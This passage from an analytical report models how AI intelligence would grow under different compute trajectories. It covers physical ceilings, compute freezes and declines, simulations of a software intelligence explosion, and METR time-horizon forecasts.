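AI could shorten the delays. Davidson and his colleagues argue that innovation will cut the longer ones. They note that fruit flies, whose brains are small biological computers, can double their numbers in days, and think effective compute might eventually double every day or so. They concede that a fly's brain is not a general-purpose computer and that artificial replicators might take longer to double. Ord also expects large reductions, but thinks every type of loop will reach a minimum duration. Today's loops last from seconds, for an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, to decades, for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The quick loops affect only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements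 if nothing else changed.

The flies show only that fast physical replication is possible in principle. The two years it takes to build a data centre is a better guide to how fast compute can grow around 2028 to 2030, when a shortage of compute would first matter.

### Physical ceilings

Physics also limits how much computation a given amount of energy and matter can perform. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and by Landauer's principle, erasing each bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the present paradigm and a millionfold in total as it approaches this limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. Energy captured on Earth might allow production to grow another 100,000-fold, and capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply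 that by a billion.

The next table adds these steps together and uses the growth rule to convert them into intelligence (arithmetic).

| Ceiling reached | Growth in compute | Gain in intelligence, k = 4 | Gain, k = 5 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chips of the present kind | 10² | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 10^6 | 100 times | 32 times | 8.6 |
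| Plus energy captured on Earth | 10^11 | 4,600 times | 560 times | 15.7 |
| Plus all of the Sun's output | 10^20 | 4.6 million times | 100,000 times | 28.6 |

At k = 4, compute reaches its ceiling well before software does. Improving software by the full 10^12-fold would take 10^36 times today's compute, far more than the Sun could power (arithmetic). These ceilings are uncertain by several powers of ten. But because intelligence rises only with the cube root of compute at k = 4, a 1,000-fold error in the compute ceiling changes the intelligence ceiling by a factor of ten.

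Exponential growth must end at the edge of the solar system, if it gets that far. Ord notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy and that growth beyond it would be "slow and cubic". The nearest star is more than four years away even at nearly the speed of light. Because nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation that has been expanding for t years can occupy at most a sphere with a radius proportional to t. The sphere's volume, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows as t³. The yearly growth rate is therefore about 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

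Cubic growth in compute still doesn't produce a plateau. By the earlier rule for compute that grows as a power of time, intelligence then grows as

t^(4/(k−1)).

Intelligence then grows as the square of time for k = 3, as time to the power 4/3 for k = 4, and linearly for k = 5. For k = 10 it grows slightly more slowly than the square root of time. With k = 4, each doubling of intelligence takes about 1.7 times as long as the one before, compared with eight times as long on fixed compute (arithmetic).

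Real expansion would fall short of this. The galaxy is a disc only about a thousand light-years thick, so after some centuries the number of stars within reach grows more like t² than t³, and intelligence at k = 4 grows linearly. Computers thousands of light-years apart would also need thousands of years to exchange results, so much of the added compute could not contribute to a single research programme. And because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, with enough usable energy for a finite number of bit erasures. Once a civilisation with ordinary, irreversible computers has used up that energy, the total compute it has ever used stops growing, and so does its intelligence.

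## What happens if compute grows too slowly

With k = 4 and compute growing fivefold a year, intelligence doubles every 1.3 years. The table shows how long the next three doublings take if a project's compute has long grown at that rate and then grows more slowly, stays constant or shrinks (arithmetic).

| Compute from now on | First doubling | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
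| Grows fivefold a year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | Doubles every 1.3 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | Doubles every 2.3 years |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 2.9 years | 6.3 years | 7.7 years | Doubles every 7.9 years |
| Stays constant | 4.3 years | 35 years | 278 years | Each doubling takes 8 times as long as the last |
| Falls 10% a year | 5.8 years | Never | Never | Ceiling at 2.5 times the present level |
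| Halves every year | Never | Never | Never | Ceiling at 1.5 times the present level |

Only the last two rows show a true plateau. But a freeze also leads to a plateau in practice, because nobody alive when the freeze starts would see the third doubling.

### Slower growth, a freeze and a decline

Compute growth could fall to around 1.3-fold a year if companies stopped raising their spending and relied on better chips. If performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, constant spending would eventually make compute grow 1.49-fold a year, and intelligence would double every 5.2 years (arithmetic). Large expansions are also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, but building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years.

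A shortfall in compute slows progress gradually. On the day compute stops growing, the project still has all its chips, and intelligence is still rising at its old rate. That rate halves after about seven and a half months. Intelligence grew 71% a year before the freeze. It grows 38% in the first year of the freeze, 17% in the second, 11% in the third and about 3% in the tenth (arithmetic).

Tadepalli derives a general formula for this loss of speed when compute and human labour are both fixed. Each 1% increase in total research done changes the growth rate of AI technology by r − 1 percent. For k = 4, r is 0.25, so the growth rate falls by 0.75% each time.

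A temporary freeze in compute delays progress by about as long as the freeze lasts. If compute stays constant for two years and then grows fivefold a year again, intelligence ends up two years behind its old path and stays there (arithmetic). The research done during the freeze still counts, but it soon becomes a tiny part of the total.

Unlike a freeze, a lasting decline can limit the total compute the project will ever use. If compute falls 10% a year, all future years together provide only as much as 9.5 years at the present level, which is enough to raise intelligence at most 2.5-fold. Even keeping compute constant requires some chip production, because old chips fail. If factories stopped delivering chips and a tenth of the existing ones failed each year, compute would fall at this 10% rate.

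Intelligence can keep growing without limit even if compute declines. If compute falls to half its starting level after one year, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the cumulative total still grows without limit. Intelligence would double after 76 years and double again after about 10^17 years, which is millions of times the age of the universe. Growth also has no ceiling if compute drops by 90% once and then stays constant. Each doubling then takes ten times as long as it would if compute had stayed at its starting level, so the first takes 43 years (arithmetic).

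### When each generation starts afresh

In the model where no generation inherits research from the last, intelligence stops rising at a ceiling if compute stops growing. The ceiling is proportional to the compute the project has built up, raised to the power 1/(k−1). By this formula, when k = 4, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 25, and another thousandfold would raise it to about 250. Each thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year.

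Most of that rise has already happened by the time compute stops growing. Suppose that compute has long grown fivefold per generation and that k is 4. All later generations together can then improve on the systems at work when growth stops by a factor of only 2.04. If research accumulates instead, intelligence takes 4.3 years to double and another 35 to double again (arithmetic).

The two models therefore differ on whether progress ever ends, but they give similar forecasts for the first few decades after compute stops growing. Over that period, progress depends far more on how much compute the project already has than on whether the model predicts an eventual plateau.

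### Simulated software progress on fixed compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates a freeze in compute that begins when AI takes over all AI research. The starting system can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Better software then enlarges the AI workforce, while the compute for experiments stays constant. Software doubles when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies would help, which is close to a doubling of intelligence as this report defines it.

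Davidson and Houlden run the model many times, drawing four parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement in training efficiency | 10^6 times | 10^11 times | 10^16 times |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

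Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the last parameter. Doublings speed up while r is above 1. But r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do, so every run eventually slows down and plateaus.

In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. These figures compare software progress alone with past progress from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress. They warn that at most the first digit of their results is meaningful.

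The initial speed-up largely determines these results. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, the chosen range of initial speed-ups would give at least three years of progress in one year about 60% of the time, and at least ten years of progress about 17% of the time (arithmetic). The full simulation gives nearly the same percentages. At the median settings, r drops below 1 after training efficiency has improved by just under two orders of magnitude, and by then the pace has risen by less than a third from its starting value (own calculation).

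There is little evidence for that speed-up. Five AI researchers' survey answers imply a tenfold speed-up in software progress when they were asked about the total, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of gains separately. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

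They also assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. At an elasticity of 0.83, 900 times the labour would speed up research tenfold, which is still enough to fit three years of progress into one year. At 0.71, the speed-up would be 4.8-fold, which is not enough without further acceleration (arithmetic).

Davidson and Houlden's range for r corresponds to k between 0.3 and 2.5, so it leaves out cubic and steeper difficulty. With k = 4 and their median values for the initial speed-up and p, software would double about 5.4 times in the first year and 1.1 times in the second. The first year's gains would equal about eight months of AI progress at the recent overall pace. Even with a 32-fold initial speed-up, they would equal slightly less than a year's worth (own calculation). Fully automated research would therefore not make up for the lost growth in compute in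 either case, even in the first year, and it would fall much further short after that.

Davidson and Houlden's starting value for r already includes a deduction for frozen hardware. When compute grows, researchers can train at new scales, each with its own easy discoveries, and a freeze ends this. To size the deduction, Davidson and Houlden use two estimates of how quickly image-recognition training became more efficient. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in the estimate that holds performance fixed, and every 9 months in the other. They reduce r from 3 to 1.7 in the same proportion, then to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse before full automation. The deduction for frozen hardware would have to be much larger if nearly all efficiency gains depend on scale, as experiments by Gundlach and his colleagues suggest.

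The estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning. They then guess how far beyond the human brain better data and learning methods could go. Much of this room doesn't matter for the first year, because progress slows long before it reaches the limit.

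Two variants give similar results. In one, the laboratory has to retrain its systems from scratch and uses some of its software gains to shorten the training runs. The figures for three and ten years become 57% and 19%. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research before taking it over completely, and the figures are 59% and 32%.

Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result by holding r constant. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden's median starting value for r is at the bottom of that range, and in their model r begins to fall immediately.

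A freeze at k = 4 also looks less severe with Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6 for the duplication parameter λ. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by only about 52%, whereas the freeze times in the first table assume that it doubles the speed. The three doublings after a freeze then take 2.6, 9 and 31 years instead of 4.3, 35 and 278 (own calculation). Progress would still slow greatly, but all three doublings could happen within one person's lifetime.

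### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues study how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Experiments improve that efficiency at a rate that depends only on the compute available for them and on how hard new ideas are to find. A slowdown therefore reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

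If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. Because these are continuous rates, halving fivefold annual growth gives 2.24-fold growth, not 2.5-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending on compute, and assume that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They forecast that AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, they forecast a delay of seven years relative to that trend.

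The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The same happens in the fourth-power example. If compute growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the first doubling of intelligence arrives about six months late, the second 1.4 years late and the third 2.3 years late (arithmetic).

Whitfill and colleagues found a slight levelling-off at high training compute, based on only two families of models. If it continues, the delay to a one-week horizon would be seven years instead of the two in their main forecast.

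Assuming that only compute drives algorithmic progress rules out a self-sustaining software explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, because the number of researchers keeps growing. They leave out AI researchers, but even with those included, efficiency would end up growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute if AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency and r is too low for the loop to sustain itself (own derivation). The forecast mainly leaves out the extra speed that AI would add while it takes over the work.

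METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts a milder effect. Limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", partly because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring the one-month horizon sooner. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, companies are less able to compensate by investing in algorithms, because developing better algorithms requires experiments that need compute.

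Recent data cast doubt on another of their premises, that the time horizon and compute both grow at constant rates. Since 2024, METR has measured the horizon doubling every 89 days, or growing 17-fold a year, which is far faster than OpenAI's compute has grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts a one-month horizon about eight doublings beyond OpenAI's o1 model, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days each. At 89 days each, they would take just under two years. A slowdown that starts in 2028 could therefore come too late to delay that milestone. It would still delay later ones, and the faster trend casts more doubt on the exact dates than on the claim that slower compute growth delays progress.

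### What could soften a shortfall

A laboratory that runs short of compute could shift chips from customers to research, choose its experiments better or make its models run on less compute. Each would help, but most of these gains multiply useful compute only once, while long-run progress depends on how fast compute keeps growing. The table shows how much time such a gain saves when k = 4 (arithmetic).

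| Growth of compute | Useful compute doubles once | Useful compute rises tenfold once |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 5 months ahead | 1.4 years ahead |
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months ahead | 2.5 years ahead |
| 1.3-fold a year | 2.6 years ahead | 8.8 years ahead |
| None | Each later doubling takes half as long | Each later doubling takes a tenth as long |

A tenfold gain saves more time when compute grows slowly, but in every row it eventually leaves the systems 2.15 times as intelligent as they would have been without it.

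Moving chips from customers to research is the quickest of these measures. If a laboratory uses half its compute to serve customers, it can double its research compute by closing the service. But it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips, so closing the service could bring progress forward by a few months and then slow it for years. Even a project that starts with a fifth of the world's AI compute and takes over the rest gains only a factor of five, or one year of growth at the old pace.

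Choosing experiments better could matter more, because laboratories may waste much of their experimental compute. The research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, lists smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute as ways that abundant AI labour could bring gains. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for that work expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow their progress by only 40%. This suggests that they would drop their least useful experiments first. But their estimate is a guess about conditions they hadn't experienced, and a second tenfold cut would force them to drop more useful experiments.

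Removing waste also has a limit. If 80% of experiments teach researchers nothing, avoiding all of them makes the compute five times as useful, but that gain can't be repeated. To change the long-run rate, researchers would have to learn a certain percentage more from each unit of compute every year. The growth rule already includes this improvement as part of rising intelligence, so adding it as extra compute would count it twice.

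The same applies to more efficient inference (running a trained model). Engineers can store a model's numbers less precisely, train a small model to imitate a large one, or send easy tasks to smaller models. If the same chips can then do more AI research, intelligence has risen by definition. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at about 1 to 2 for these efficiency gains alone, which puts k between 0.5 and 1. If that holds on fixed compute, the lower k makes the problem much milder than the fourth-power example suggests, but more efficient inference is not an additional source of compute.

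More efficient inference frees some of the chips that serve customers. If half of all compute serves customers and demand stays the same, a tenfold cut in the compute needed to serve them would raise the share available for research from 50% to 95%. Even if serving customers took no compute, research compute would only double. In practice, lower prices would probably attract more use, which would take up some of the freed chips.

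Large discoveries could also partly make up for a shortfall in compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that laboratories often find ways to make their compute go about 1.2 times as far, sometimes twice as far, and occasionally ten times. A forecast based on k already includes these discoveries, because they are what research produces. But they could become rarer if compute stopped growing, and Epoch AI ran experiments on a small version of GPT-2 to test whether the most important ones depend on having more compute.

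### Effects after research stalls

If AI stops getting better at AI research, companies can still use the systems they have. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. If progress then stopped, companies would still have a research workforce far larger than any that has existed.

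If the freeze begins after full automation, progress could stop at a much higher level. Davidson and Houlden describe a case in which six years' worth of progress turns 30,000 expert-level systems that think 30 times as fast as people into 30 million that think 120 times as fast, on the same compute. Multiplying number by speed gives a 4,000-fold increase in the amount of thinking, and each system is also much more capable than the best human researcher. With k = 4, the first year would raise research ability about 40-fold, so the gain would be large even if progress fizzled out.

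Whether the stalled system is superhuman depends on when compute runs short. If that happens before AI can do all of AI research, the system may still depend on people for some tasks. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that an explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm, a lack of training data or weaknesses in the AI that started it. So systems that stall for different reasons could end up at quite different levels of intelligence.

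A laboratory would also have less reason to use compute for research if progress stalled. In the tenth year of a freeze at k = 4, another year of research raises intelligence by only about 3%. If research uses half the chips, moving them to other work immediately doubles the amount of that work. AI's effects on the economy could therefore grow fastest just after AI has nearly stopped improving.

These effects would take time. Chan and colleagues point out that even systems that surpass people at everything might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation cause delays. They also expect some harms to arrive faster than remedies. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

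An AI system that stalls for lack of compute could still be used to end the shortage. In its work on the three types of intelligence explosion, Forethought argues that even if software progress levels off quickly, AI could still design better chips and later run the factories that make them. If this increased compute a thousandfold, intelligence would eventually rise tenfold at k = 4. The first chips would take years to arrive, and the systems designing them would hardly improve in the meantime.
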